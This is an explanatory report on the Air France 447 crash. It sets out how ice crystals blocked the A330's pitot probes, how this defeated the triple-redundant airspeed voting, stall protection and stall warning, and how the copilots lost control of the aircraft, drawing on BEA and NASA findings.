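# Air France 447 and the late-appearing failures of fly-by-wire airliners

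## How fly-by-wire airliners are controlled

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic Ocean, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident authority, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), concluded in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the speed probes, that the autopilot had disconnected, and that the two copilots had then lost control of the flight path. The first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls had entered service 21 years earlier, and the accident raises the question of how a technology can work well for two decades and then fail in a way that did not show when it was new. A French lower court cleared Airbus and Air France in 2023, but an appeals court convicted both of corporate manslaughter in May 2026, according to Insurance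 Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

### Lift, angle of attack and stall

A wing produces lift by deflecting the oncoming air downwards. The lift depends on the air pressure, the square of the speed, and a lift coefficient that varies with the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The angle of attack is different from the angle of the nose above the horizon. When an aircraft is falling fast with its nose slightly raised, the air meets it from below, and its angle of attack can be very large.

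As the angle of attack grows, the lift coefficient rises to a maximum and then falls. Beyond the angle where it peaks, called the critical angle, the wing is stalled, and pulling the nose up further deepens the stall. Pilots recover by lowering the nose until the angle of attack drops below the critical angle, and the aircraft loses height as they do so. The airframe often shakes during a stall, which is known as buffet.

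In level flight lift has to equal weight. BEA investigators write this balance as

m·g = K · Ps · Cl · M²

where m·g is the weight, Ps the pressure of the surrounding air, Cl the lift coefficient, M the Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) and K a constant for the aircraft. At high altitude Ps is small, so the wing needs a larger coefficient or a higher Mach number to carry the same weight. A high Mach number also lowers the angle at which trouble begins. Both effects eat into the margin. For an A330 cruising at Mach 0.8, only about 1.5 degrees separate the normal angle of attack from the one that sets off the stall warning, which corresponds to roughly 40 knots of speed.

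The A330's cockpit did not display the angle of attack directly. Pilots judged their distance from a stall mainly by airspeed, which works well as long as the airspeed reading is accurate.

### How an aircraft measures its speed

An airliner computes its airspeed from two pressures. Sensors on the fuselage measure static pressure, the pressure of the undisturbed air. A pitot probe, a heated tube facing forwards, measures total pressure, which is higher because the tube brings the oncoming air to rest. The faster the aircraft, the larger the ratio between the two. Below the speed of sound the standard relation is

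Pt / Ps = (1 + 0.2 M²)^3.5

so at Mach 0.8 the total pressure is about 1.52 times the static pressure. If something blocks the tube, as ice did on Air France 447, the measured total pressure can sink towards the static pressure and the computed speed collapses, although the aircraft has not slowed down.

The computers use the same pressures to calculate calibrated airspeed, the speed pilots fly by. It reflects the pressure of the airflow on the aircraft and, at high altitude, is much lower than the aircraft's speed through the air. In BEA's example, an A330 at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 has a calibrated airspeed of 272 knots but moves through the air at 461 knots. The computers also calculate altitude from static pressure. On this model they correct it using the Mach number, so an error in the measured total pressure also slightly affects the altitude reading.

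The A330 has three pitot probes, feeding three separate speed calculations: one for the captain's side, one for the first officer's, and one standby.

### Autopilot, autothrust and flight director

Fly-by-wire is separate from the autopilot, though people often confuse the two. The autopilot steers the aircraft along a path the crew selects, such as a fixed altitude and heading. Autothrust adjusts engine power, for instance to hold a speed. The flight director only displays guidance. It draws two crossbars on the pilot's main display, one for pitch and one for roll, and a pilot who keeps them centred follows the computed path by hand.

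On the A330, two guidance computers run the autopilot, the autothrust and the flight director crossbars, and they need valid data from at least two of the three air data units. Without it, the autopilot disconnects with an alarm, the thrust stays locked at its last value until a pilot takes over the levers, and the crossbars disappear. When two units agree again, the crossbars return automatically unless the crew has switched them off, but the autopilot and autothrust stay off until someone presses a button.

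With the autopilot off, a pilot flies by hand. On a fly-by-wire aircraft this still means flying through computers.

### From the stick to the control surfaces

On older airliners, cables, pulleys and hydraulic valves link the pilot's controls to the elevators on the tail, which pitch the nose up or down, and to the ailerons and spoilers on the wings, which roll the aircraft. Fly-by-wire replaces this mechanical link. Computers process inputs from the pilot or autopilot and send electrical signals to the actuators that move these control surfaces (Airbus, 2023).

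Fly-by-wire reached airliners in stages. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, a 2006 paper by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, traces it to Concorde, whose analogue system sent the stick's commands to the surfaces electrically and had a mechanical back-up. In the early 1980s, digital systems took over some surfaces on aircraft such as the Airbus A310. The A320, which entered service in the first quarter of 1988, was the first airliner on which digital computers controlled all the surfaces through high-level control laws. French authorities certified the closely related A340 in December 1992 and the A330 in October 1993, and Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, entered service in the mid-1990s. By 2006, the Airbus family had flown more than 40 million hours.

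In a retrospective talk, *The Past Shapes the Future*, Traverse (2026) said the A320 broke with the past in two ways, by using software in critical functions and by limiting the pilot's authority. Airbus had already tried the ideas out with pilots, on Concorde in 1978 and on an A300 in 1983 and 1985.

Engineers call the limits on authority "envelope protection." On an Airbus in its normal state, the computers will not carry out a command that would take the aircraft outside set bounds. According to *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, the A330's limits are 30 degrees nose up, 15 degrees nose down and 67 degrees of bank. Stall protection takes priority over the other protections. Even if a pilot holds the stick fully back, the angle of attack stays below the stall. If there is too little thrust for level flight, the aircraft descends without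 stalling.

On Boeing's 777, by contrast, the controls become heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it.

Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* credits envelope protection with a 90% reduction in loss-of-control events compared with the previous generation of jets. This is the manufacturer's own comparison, and the two generations differ in more than their flight controls, so envelope protection may not account for the whole reduction. Even part of it would be a large gain in safety.

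### The control laws

A control law is the rule the computers use to translate stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The A330 has a normal law, plus a direct law and two versions of an alternate law for when faults arise. The table combines descriptions from BEA and SKYbrary.

| Law | Stick forward or back commands | Stick sideways commands | Protections that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
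| Normal | Load factor | Rate of roll | Pitch attitude, bank angle, load factor, high speed, high angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Rate of roll | Load factor, bank angle |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Position of ailerons and spoilers | Load factor |
| Direct | Position of elevators | Position of ailerons and spoilers | None |

Load factor is lift divided by weight. It is 1 g in level flight and higher in a pull-up. With the stick at neutral, the computers hold 1 g and trim the tail automatically to keep it there, even while the speed changes. This is comfortable for the pilot, but it removes a cue that the aircraft is slowing. On a conventional aircraft, a loss of speed tends to lower the nose, and the pilot has to pull harder and harder to keep it up. Under a load factor law, the computers raise the angle of attack as the aircraft slows to keep lift equal to weight, and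 the pilot feels no change in the stick.

In normal law, the stall protection prevents this. In alternate law, the stick still commands load factor, but the BEA considers the angle-of-attack protection lost. SKYbrary describes a weaker substitute in alternate 1, a nose-down command at low speed, but the computers derive it from airspeed, so it doesn't help when the airspeed readings are wrong.

The pilots still have a stall warning, which consists of a synthetic voice calling "stall, stall", a cricket-like sound and a light. It depends on the angle-of-attack sensors, which need enough airflow to give a sensible reading. When all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the system therefore treats the angle-of-attack values as invalid and the warning stops. The designers did this to prevent false alarms.

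### Why three channels, and what defeats them

When two instruments disagree, a third can show which one is faulty. The A330's primary flight control computers normally use the median, or middle value, of three airspeeds, so a single wild value has no effect. If one speed strays too far from the other two, the computers discard it and average the remaining pair. If those two then diverge as well, the computers discard both and switch to alternate 2 law. They also switch to this law if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second, which is far faster than drag can slow an airliner in cruise.

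The flight control system drops protections after certain faults because a protection can move the elevators against the pilot's wishes, and one acting on false data can push down the nose of an aircraft that is flying normally. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which examined the A330's flight controls after a 2008 accident to a Qantas aircraft, explains that the system can no longer provide the protections with the required reliability after such faults.

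The argument for triple channels depends on multiplying small probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that each channel fails once in 100,000 flight hours and that the failures are independent. The probability that a given pair fails in the same hour is then 10⁻¹⁰, and the three possible pairs bring the total to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Regulators require catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", which Traverse and colleagues translate as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so the design meets the limit. But if one channel failure in a thousand has a cause that disables all three channels together, such events occur at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, about thirty times as often as the coincidences and ten times over the limit. A fourth channel of the same kind would not help, because the same cause would disable it too.

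Airbus designed its flight controls to guard against common-cause failures, in which a single fault disables several computers at once. The A330 has three primary flight control computers and two simpler secondary ones. The two types use different hardware and software, and the computers sit in separate places on the aircraft. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that repeats the calculation as a check, and different teams wrote the software for the two channels.

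Traverse and colleagues cite two in-service failures as evidence for having a second, dissimilar type of computer. On an A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the rising temperature knocked out both main computers for the elevators and ailerons, because one batch contained a component whose temperature range did not quite match the specification. On an A340 flight, a peculiar fault in a single component temporarily disabled the logic of all three primary computers.

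But dissimilar computers protect only against faults in the computers. If they all use sensors of the same design, exposed to the same weather, a fault in those sensors affects every computer. If the sensor readings scatter or drop abruptly, the computers detect the fault by comparing them, and the aircraft reverts to a law with fewer protections, as it did on Air France 447. The aircraft is then harder to fly, but the computers do not oppose the crew's inputs. If two sensors go wrong together by a similar amount, they outvote the third, and the computers reject the only correct reading. ATSB investigators found that Airbus had identified this second case for the angle-of-attack sensors when it developed the A330 and A340, and had judged a simultaneous failure of two units to be extremely improbable.

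### Late failure modes

A failure is a single event, such as one probe heater burning out on one flight. A failure mode is a distinct way a system can fail, such as ice blocking several probes at once. In this report, a late failure mode is one that people first recognise as dangerous long after the technology has entered service. Milder instances may have appeared in airline reports for years before then without anyone treating them as a threat to the aircraft.

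How late the Air France 447 accident came depends on the starting date. On the day of the accident, airliners with full digital fly-by-wire had been in service for 21 years, and the A330 type had been certified for almost 16. The model of pitot probe on the accident aircraft had been approved for the A330 in April 1998, 11 years earlier. The aircraft itself had entered service in April 2005 and had flown 18,870 hours.

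Flight control software can contain latent faults, defects that have no effect until particular conditions arise, sometimes years later. In the Qantas accident, the flight control computers commanded a sudden pitch-down in response to false angle-of-attack data from one unit. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) attributes this partly to a limitation in an algorithm that Airbus had developed in 1991 and 1992. The limitation had caused no other known pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft.

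The choice of starting date also determines which flying hours count as evidence. When a new probe model or software update is introduced, the changed part has no flying hours yet, however old the technology around it. Hours flown with the earlier version are evidence only about the parts that stayed the same.

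## How ice disabled the speed measurements

At 02:10 UTC on 1 June 2009, Air France 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet through a cluster of storm clouds near the equator. The cluster had formed from four smaller ones and stretched about 400 km from east to west. BEA investigators could not conclude from satellite images that the storms were exceptional. They thought the clouds held little or no liquid water at that height. The airspeed probes instead met ice crystals, which behave very differently from the icing that aircraft designers had mostly worried about.

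### Ice crystals in tropical storms

Ordinary icing comes from supercooled water, droplets that stay liquid below 0 °C and freeze when an aircraft hits them. The ice builds up on wings, engine inlets and probes. Supercooled water doesn't exist below about −40 °C, so there is no risk of ice building up on the airframe. Ice crystals are already frozen, so they bounce off cold surfaces without sticking.

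Large tropical storm systems can hold large numbers of ice crystals. *High ice water content in tropical mesoscale convective systems (a conceptual model)* (Korolev, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes regions with more than 1 gram of ice per cubic metre of air, which can reach 10 km above the level where ice melts and extend for hundreds of kilometres. The crystals are typically a few hundred micrometres across, and a litre of air contains 100 to 1,000 of them. Cloud ice normally starts on certain airborne particles, but just above the melting level the researchers found roughly a million to 100 million times as many small crystals as those particles could explain. They hypothesise that drops shatter as they freeze and scatter fragments that grow into new crystals, and that drops circulating through the melting level amplify the process. The evidence is partly indirect, because instruments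 on a research aircraft crossing a storm can detect the fragments but don't record the drops shattering.

These regions show up poorly on a pilot's weather radar. The echo from a small particle grows with the sixth power of its diameter, while its mass grows only with the cube. For the same total mass of ice, crystals a tenth as wide return about a thousandth of the echo. The regions usually appear on the cockpit display in green, the colour for weak echoes. The crews in thirteen earlier cases of temporary loss of speed readings on A330s and A340s told the BEA that they had seen no significant echoes on their chosen path, though they had noticed active areas nearby or below.

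Three of those crews reported rain or ice, but twelve of the thirteen events happened in air colder than −40 °C, where rain seems impossible. According to Strapp, Schwarzenboeck and colleagues in *Comparisons of Cloud In-Situ Microphysical Properties of Deep Convective Clouds*, the "rain" that pilots see in such clouds is ice crystals melting on the heated windscreen. Better forecasts might help crews avoid ice crystals, which their radar shows poorly. *AviaSafe* (2026) presents a machine-learning model that predicts cloud ice, liquid water, rain and snow separately.

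### How crystals block a heated probe

Each pitot probe on the A330 has a heater and drain holes that let water out. Three separate computers run the heaters continuously in flight, and BEA found no malfunction in any of them.

Ice crystals that would bounce off the outside of the probe can fly straight into its opening. The pressure reading stays correct as long as the heater melts them and the drains remove the water as fast as they arrive. If they arrive faster, they build up inside the tube and block it, and the measured total pressure falls towards the static pressure. Once the aircraft leaves the densest part of the cloud, the heater clears the blockage and the reading recovers. BEA puts the usual duration at one or two minutes, and the longest continuous loss in the thirteen earlier events was three minutes and twenty seconds. A mechanic inspecting the probe after landing would probably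 find nothing wrong with it.

NASA has since studied the process on its DC-8 research aircraft. *Air Data Probe Anomalies in Flight Through Measured High Ice Water Content* (Ratvasky, Strapp and colleagues, 2024) analyses 71 pitot anomalies from three flight campaigns. According to the paper, the crystals melt wholly or partly in the heated inlet, and the water can then refreeze and block the tube completely. The heater therefore contributes to the blockage by turning crystals that would not stick into water that can freeze in place. Meltwater also affects temperature probes, where it runs close to the sensing element and pulls the reading towards 0 °C. In twelve of BEA's thirteen events, the recorded temperature rose by 10 to 20 degrees, sometimes before the speeds went wrong, which suggests that crystals were already entering the temperature probe.

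No single ice concentration marks the point where a probe fails. *Summary of the NASA/FAA High Ice Water Content and Aerosols Flight Campaign* (Ratvasky, 2023) describes DC-8 flights in July 2022 that gave quite different results in similar clouds. On 8 July the aircraft spent 12 minutes in cloud with more than 1 gram of ice per cubic metre, with a peak of 2.37 grams, and the probe system behind the pilot's display malfunctioned twice. On 27 July it spent 45 minutes in such cloud at the same altitude and temperature, with a slightly higher peak, and nothing went wrong. Ratvasky notes that graupel (soft ice pellets) may have been a factor on 8 July.

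The worst flight was on 10 July, when the DC-8 met the highest ice concentration of the campaign, 3.70 grams per cubic metre, and the pilot's and copilot's systems both gave false readings. A separate research pitot probe on the same aircraft worked throughout the campaign. A cloud that disables two probes may therefore leave a third working, at least if the third is a different model, but the A330's three probes were all the same model.

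### From a lost pressure to a wrong speed

In an example from the BEA, an A330 is flying at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 into a 30-knot headwind when ice blocks one probe. The ice reduces the measured total pressure until the aircraft computes a Mach number of 0.3.

| Quantity | True value | Value computed with the iced probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Calibrated airspeed | 272 knots | 97 knots |
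| Altitude | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
| Outside air temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| True airspeed | 461 knots | 182 knots |
| Wind | 30 knots from ahead | 249 knots from behind |

The pressure formula from the previous section gives the first two rows. At 35,000 feet, the static pressure in a standard atmosphere is about 238 hectopascals. The total pressure is 1.52 times that at Mach 0.8, or 363 hectopascals, but only 1.06 times at Mach 0.3, or 254. So losing 30% of the total pressure is enough to produce the whole error. The effect is so strong because airspeed depends on the difference between the two pressures, which shrinks from 125 hectopascals to about 15.

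The other errors follow from the wrong Mach number. Air warms up as the temperature probe brings it to rest, so the computers have to remove this heating to find the true outside temperature:

T(outside) = T(measured) / (1 + 0.2 M²)

with both temperatures in kelvin. In the example the probe measures about −26 °C. With a Mach number of 0.8 the formula gives −54 °C, and with 0.3 it removes too little heat and gives −31 °C. True airspeed is the Mach number times the speed of sound, which depends on temperature, and comes out at 182 knots. The inertial system, which doesn't use the pitot probes, still correctly shows the aircraft covering the ground at 431 knots. The computers attribute the difference of 249 knots to a tailwind.

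The altitude error is smaller. It comes from the Mach-dependent correction to static pressure, which the A330-200 needs in cruise because airflow around the fuselage makes its sensors read slightly high. In the conditions of Air France 447, the indicated altitude would fall by 300 to 350 feet on the captain's and first officer's channels, but by only about 80 feet on the standby channel because its sensors are elsewhere on the fuselage. The displayed vertical speed also jumps briefly.

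One blocked tube can thus make several instruments look faulty. On Air France 447, even the collision avoidance system reported a fault. According to BEA, this system compares the aircraft's altitude with its own prediction and stops working when the two differ too much. The errors spread in a similar way on NASA's DC-8 in 2022. In *Air Data Use (Final)*, Ratvasky describes how the iced probes corrupted the Mach number, which in turn corrupted the recorded temperatures, so he had to produce corrected data for the researchers.

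### How three channels failed together

The flight control computers use the median of the three airspeeds, so one iced probe does no harm. If the channels read 272, 272 and 97 knots, the median is still 272. If a second probe ices up and the readings become 272, 97 and 97, the median is 97, even though one probe still measures the correct speed.

The computers guard against this in two ways. If one speed differs too much from the other two, they reject it and average the remaining pair. If that pair then disagrees, they reject it as well and change to alternate 2 law. They also change to alternate 2 if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots within a second, which catches cases where two probes fail almost at once, before the comparison has identified either as faulty.

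BEA reconstructed the sequence on Air France 447 as follows. Times are in seconds after 2:10:00 UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3.5 to 5 | The first officer's speed falls |
| 4 to 5 | The captain's speed falls for less than a second; the autopilot disconnects and the control law changes to alternate 2 |
| 7 to 10 | The standby speed falls temporarily; the autothrust and the flight directors are lost within the following second |
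| about 8 | The captain's speed falls again |
| 14 | The standby speed falls again |
| 46 at the latest | The first officer's probe is clear of ice for good |

All three channels started to fail within about four seconds. The captain's speed first dropped for less than a second, but the first officer's was also low at that moment, and two low speeds out of three were enough to trip the monitoring of the pitot probes. The aircraft then stayed in alternate law until it hit the sea a little over four minutes later, although the captain's and first officer's speeds were both valid again by 2:10:46. The change of law also lasted for the rest of the flight in twelve of the thirteen earlier events.

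Some of this timing is uncertain because the flight data recorder did not store the first officer's airspeed. The investigators reconstructed that speed from the memories of the guidance computers, the recorder's other data and the maintenance messages that the aircraft had sent by satellite. They concluded that the first officer's probe could have been iced for either a long or a short period, and could not tell which was more likely.

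The messages were the main evidence about the speeds for almost two years, until search teams recovered the recorders from the seabed in May 2011. BEA could link 21 of the 24 messages to problems with the speed measurements, so investigators had identified the inconsistent airspeeds well before they could tell what the pilots had done.

### The stall warning

The stall warning, the safeguard that remains in alternate law, sounds when the highest valid angle-of-attack reading exceeds a threshold that depends on the Mach number. The threshold is about 10 degrees at Mach 0.3 and below, and about 4 degrees at Mach 0.8, because a wing reaches its limits at a smaller angle when it flies faster. Airbus set the thresholds so that the warning sounds before the airframe starts to shake.

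The warning computer sets the threshold using the highest of the three Mach numbers it treats as valid. This is cautious, because a higher Mach number means a lower threshold and an earlier warning. The method works as long as one probe is free of ice. When all three are iced, even the highest Mach number is far too low, and the threshold jumps from about 4 degrees to about 10.

The BEA thinks this probably happened on Air France 447. The cockpit voice recorder recorded the stall warning twice, at about 2:10:10 and 2:10:13, for less than a second each time. The investigators calculated that the second warning should have continued until 2:10:15.5 and that a third should have sounded between 2:10:17 and 2:10:19. The angles of attack were high enough to justify both, but the false threshold was well above them.

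Later in the flight, the stall warning stopped because the measured airspeeds fell below the 60-knot cut-off. The probes were free of ice by then, but the aircraft was falling at an extreme angle of attack. The warning restarted whenever at least one angle-of-attack reading became valid again, which happened ten times after 2:11:45. This pattern was hard for the pilots to interpret.

Alternate law also adds a marker to the speed scale on the pilots' displays, showing the speed at which the stall warning would sound. The marker disappears when the flight control computers reject the air data. The same ice could therefore remove the protection, the marker and, for some seconds, the warning.

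### What the certification tests covered

The certification code for the A330 required heated pitot probes that would keep working in the icing conditions defined in its Appendix C. The appendix describes two kinds of cloud, both made of supercooled water. One is 17.4 nautical miles long with a modest amount of water, and extends up to 22,000 feet and down to −30 °C. The other is 2.6 nautical miles long with much more water, and extends up to 30,000 feet and down to −40 °C. Air France 447 was 5,000 feet above the higher altitude limit, in a cloud made of ice. A probe could meet Appendix C without being tested in such a cloud.

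Airbus tested for more than the code required. Ten of its 26 test points covered Appendix C, and the other sixteen went further. The Appendix C tests had generous margins. Engineers ran the heater at 106 volts instead of 115, which reduced its heat by about 15%, and used three to four times the water concentration. From 1995 Airbus added its own requirements for ice crystals, for crystals mixed with supercooled water, and for rain. But the size of the crystals at cruising altitude was not well known, and the specification assumed a diameter of 1 millimetre.

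Testing was also limited because no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition an aircraft may meet. If a test called for an airspeed of 190 metres per second and the tunnel reached only 161, engineers raised the water concentration in proportion, for instance from 6.3 to about 7.4 grams per cubic metre, so that the same amount of ice reached the probe. They also adjusted the temperature. Certification authorities accepted this method, but it can't compensate for not knowing what the real cloud contains.

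The danger of ice crystals was discovered early, but the industry largely forgot it. Strapp and colleagues trace the discovery to British research flights near the equator between 1956 and 1958, which measured up to 6.9 grams of water per cubic metre, mostly as ice. In 1958 a British committee recommended ice-crystal tests for engines and pitot probes. A later industry working group found no further reports from before the 1990s, when engines began to lose power near storms. By 2004 the group had collected about 100 engine events that appeared to be related to weather, most of them involving ice crystals. The industry focused mainly on engines and recognized only later that the same clouds also affect airspeed measurements.

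American and European regulators added an ice-crystal envelope to their rules in 2014 and 2015, but the data behind it were also weak. The ice concentrations came from theoretical calculations, which the working group scaled to the 1950s measurements. The crystal sizes, 50 to 200 micrometres, came from instruments that shattered crystals on impact and counted the fragments.

To check the envelope, an international team made 54 research flights from Australia, French Guiana and Florida in 2014 and 2015, covering about 29,600 nautical miles in cloud. For each temperature, they calculated the ice concentration that 99% of 17.4-mile stretches stayed below. At −40 °C, roughly the temperature forecast for Air France 447's route at 34,000 feet near the equator, it was 2.14 grams per cubic metre, compared with 3.98 in the envelope. At the other temperatures, it was between 50% and 59% of the envelope's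 value. The crystals were larger than the regulators had assumed in the envelope, but smaller than Airbus's figure of 1 millimetre. Half of the ice mass was in crystals smaller than about 330 micrometres at −50 °C and about 710 micrometres at −10 °C.

Judging by these figures, the envelope seems to require enough ice, but the flights may have missed the worst clouds. They took place only in daylight, although storms over the open ocean tend to peak before dawn, and the crews probably avoided lightning more carefully than airline pilots do. The data also exclude large storms over land, where up to 41% of the engine events occur. According to EASA, the European aviation regulator, a working group is still reviewing the envelope. Manufacturers already design for the envelope. *Pitot Probe and Total Air Temperature (TAT) Probe Ice Crystal Icing Impact* (2023) presents new Collins Aerospace probes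 that meet it and, according to the company, work much better in dense ice crystals.

### The probe models before 2009

The A330 first flew with a Goodrich probe, the 0851GR. Airlines reported fluctuating or missing speeds, and in August 2001, nearly eight years before the accident, the French authority ordered them to replace the probe by the end of 2003. Engineers at the time identified ice crystals, water or both as the likely cause, in conditions near the upper limits of the probe's original specification, which predated Airbus's additions of 1995.

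As a replacement, airlines could choose either the Goodrich 0851HL, certified in November 1996, or the Thales C16195AA, certified in April 1998. Both met the stricter Airbus specification. Air France 447 had the Thales model.

Thales developed a successor, the C16195BA, in 2005 to solve a different problem, which was that A320 probes took in water in heavy rain at low altitude. It was certified for the A330 in April 2007. That September, Airbus issued a non-binding service bulletin recommending it to airlines as better in both heavy rain and severe icing. One airline, Air Caraïbes, decided to fit the new model to all its A330s after two of them lost their speed indications.

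Reports of such events rose sharply in 2008. In November of that year, Airbus revised the bulletin, still mentioning the C16195BA's advantage with water but no longer claiming one in icing. In February 2009, Thales compared the two models in icing conditions more extreme than the specification required. The C16195BA did better, but Thales cautioned that the tunnel could not reproduce all the conditions a probe may encounter in flight. Four months later, Air France 447 took off from Rio de Janeiro with three probes of the older model.

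## What the crew of Air France 447 saw and did

The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02, eight minutes before the probes iced over, and two copilots took charge. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on this type. The pilot not flying, who had taken the captain's seat, was 37 and had 6,547 hours, 4,479 of them on the type. The captain had treated the less experienced man as his deputy but never said so in front of both copilots.

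The pilot flying was worried about the storms ahead. He had repeatedly suggested climbing out of the cloud layer, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher, and the captain had given him no instructions for the crossing. At about 2:08 the pilot not flying suggested turning slightly left. The crew changed heading by 12 degrees and slowed from Mach 0.82 towards 0.80. The autothrust was still keeping engine thrust low for this reduced speed when the icing began.

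The table outlines the 4 minutes and 23 seconds from the disconnection of the autopilot to the impact, using figures from BEA.

| Time | Altitude | Nose above horizon | Angle of attack | Displayed speed | Vertical movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2:10:05 | 35,000 ft | about 2.5° | about 2.5° | 275 knots | Level |
| 2:10:36 | about 37,000 ft | falling from 11° | – | 223 knots | Climbing |
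| 2:10:51 | about 37,500 ft | 7° | about 6° | – | Climbing |
| about 2:11:10 | about 38,000 ft | 16° | 16° | 185 knots | Top of the climb |
| about 2:11:45 | about 35,000 ft | 15° or less | over 40° | Invalid | Falling at 10,000 ft per minute |
| 2:14:28 | Sea level | 16° | over 35° whenever valid | – | Falling at 10,912 ft per minute |

### The first 46 seconds

The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, setting off a warning light and an alarm that sounds like a cavalry charge. These alerted the crew that something was wrong, because the falling speed readings were much less conspicuous. The alarm did not indicate why the autopilot had disconnected. The pilot flying gave the response he had learned, "I have the controls".

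A gust from the side struck at the same moment, and the aircraft rolled 8.4 degrees to the right in two seconds. The pilot flying moved his stick left and pulled it back. Over the following seconds he moved it from side to side, almost from stop to stop, and his overcorrections kept the aircraft rolling. In alternate 2 law the aircraft responded in roll in a way he was not used to at this altitude, while its response in pitch hardly differed from normal law. BEA lists the resulting need to handle the stick differently in roll and pitch as one possible reason for his strong pitch inputs.

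He also had some reason to raise the nose. It had dropped by about 2 degrees in turbulence just before the disconnection. The ice had lowered the altitude reading on his side by about 330 feet, and his display may have shown a descent of about 600 feet per minute. But his correction was far too large for these deviations. The nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

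An airliner at cruising altitude can climb that fast only by giving up speed. If thrust exactly balances drag, the speed after a climb of height h follows from the conservation of energy:

v₂² = v₁² − 2·g·h

An aircraft flying at 461 knots (237 metres per second), as in BEA's cruise example, slows to about 380 knots if it climbs 3,000 feet (914 metres). Air France 447 lost more speed than that because its thrust was locked until 2:10:23 with the engines at 84% of their reference speed, while level flight required 95%. The high angle of attack later added a great deal of drag.

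The pilots' main source of information about faults was the ECAM, a central screen that lists them with the actions to take. Pilots learn to read it once they have the flight path under control. Several computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but their messages covered only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and autothrust and the change to alternate law. There was no message for unreliable airspeed. The screen has seven lines for messages, and their order changed quickly as more important ones arrived. One message gave a maximum speed, 330 knots or Mach 0.82, but none gave a minimum, which could have suggested to the pilots that flying too fast was the main danger.

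At 2:10:16, eleven seconds after the disconnection, the pilot not flying correctly said "we've lost the speeds", and the pilot flying made a similar remark. But neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. It begins with memory items, which pilots must know by heart: switching off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors, then setting a fixed thrust and pitch attitude, which is 5 degrees at cruising altitude. This keeps the aircraft at a safe speed without any speed reading. Instead, the pilot not flying read out fault messages in no clear order and turned on the wing anti-icing.

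Meanwhile an altitude alert, a continuous musical chord, warned that the aircraft had left its selected altitude. It sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the long stall warning. A pilot could have silenced it with a button, but the button was unlit. At 2:10:47 one of the pilots, perhaps trying to stop the noise, pressed the lit button beside it, which cancelled a different alert.

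The flight director crossbars disappeared at 2:10:08 and came back several times, because neither pilot had switched them off. When they reappeared at 2:10:17, they still guided the pilots towards the cruising altitude. From 2:10:26 their target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, and from 2:10:42 a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. A line of text on the display showed the current target, but neither pilot read it out. The aircraft was already climbing at about 6,000 feet per minute by 2:10:26, so the new target did not start the climb, though it may have prolonged it. A pilot who thought the bars were still guiding him towards the cruising altitude would have had a reason to trust them.

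The pilot not flying was also slow to notice what his colleague was doing. Each pilot of an A330 has a small stick beside his seat, and the two sticks do not move together, so one pilot cannot easily see the other's inputs. At night in cloud, there is also no visible horizon to show their effect. About 20 seconds after the disconnection, the pilot not flying saw from the instruments that the plane was climbing and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

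At 2:10:49 the nose was a little over 6 degrees above the horizon, the rolling had stopped, and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees. The wing had not stalled, and the speed on the captain's side had been correct again for 13 seconds. The pilot flying's display showed a false speed. His own probe was clear of ice by then, but his colleague, apparently trying to help, had switched the display to the third air data unit, whose probe was still blocked. The false reading lasted until about 2:11:06.

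### What startle can explain

Startle, the reaction to a sudden, unexpected event, can cause abrupt movements and temporarily make it hard to think clearly. The BEA considers it a major reason for the loss of the flight path. Cruise is the quietest part of a flight, the alarm came without warning, and the pilot flying was already anxious. The sound of ice crystals and a smell of ozone that he did not seem to recognise probably added to the strain.

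Startle accounts well for an oversized first movement of the stick, but less well for inputs that continued for most of a minute, which the investigators say are much harder to understand. They examined the pilot's seat adjustment and found nothing that would have made him pull the stick by accident. Their possible explanations include that he was focused on the rolling or the fault messages, that turbulence masked the effect of his inputs, and that he was drawn to the clear sky just above the cloud. He may also have been carrying out, more or less consciously, the climb he had wanted before the autopilot disconnected. The recordings do not show which explanation is right, because he never said what flight path he was aiming for.

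### Fifty-four seconds of stall warning

The stall warning started again at 2:10:51 and this time sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying set the engines to maximum thrust and pulled the stick back. Vibrations that were probably buffet began two seconds later. By 2:10:57 the angle of attack had reached about 10 degrees. Airbus test pilots later judged the shaking at that angle strong enough to deter a pilot from increasing it further. Neither copilot mentioned the warning or the shaking.

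As the speed fell, the automatic trim moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface on the tail, from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up within about a minute. It stayed there until impact. The aircraft slowed until it stopped climbing near 38,000 feet, then began to fall with its nose still high.

The pilots may not have mentioned the stall warning because they did not take it in. BEA cites laboratory studies in which people under a heavy workload miss sounds, especially sounds that conflict with what they see. The altitude alert had already made the cockpit noisy, and no visual display confirmed the stall, because the marker for the stall warning speed had disappeared along with the air data.

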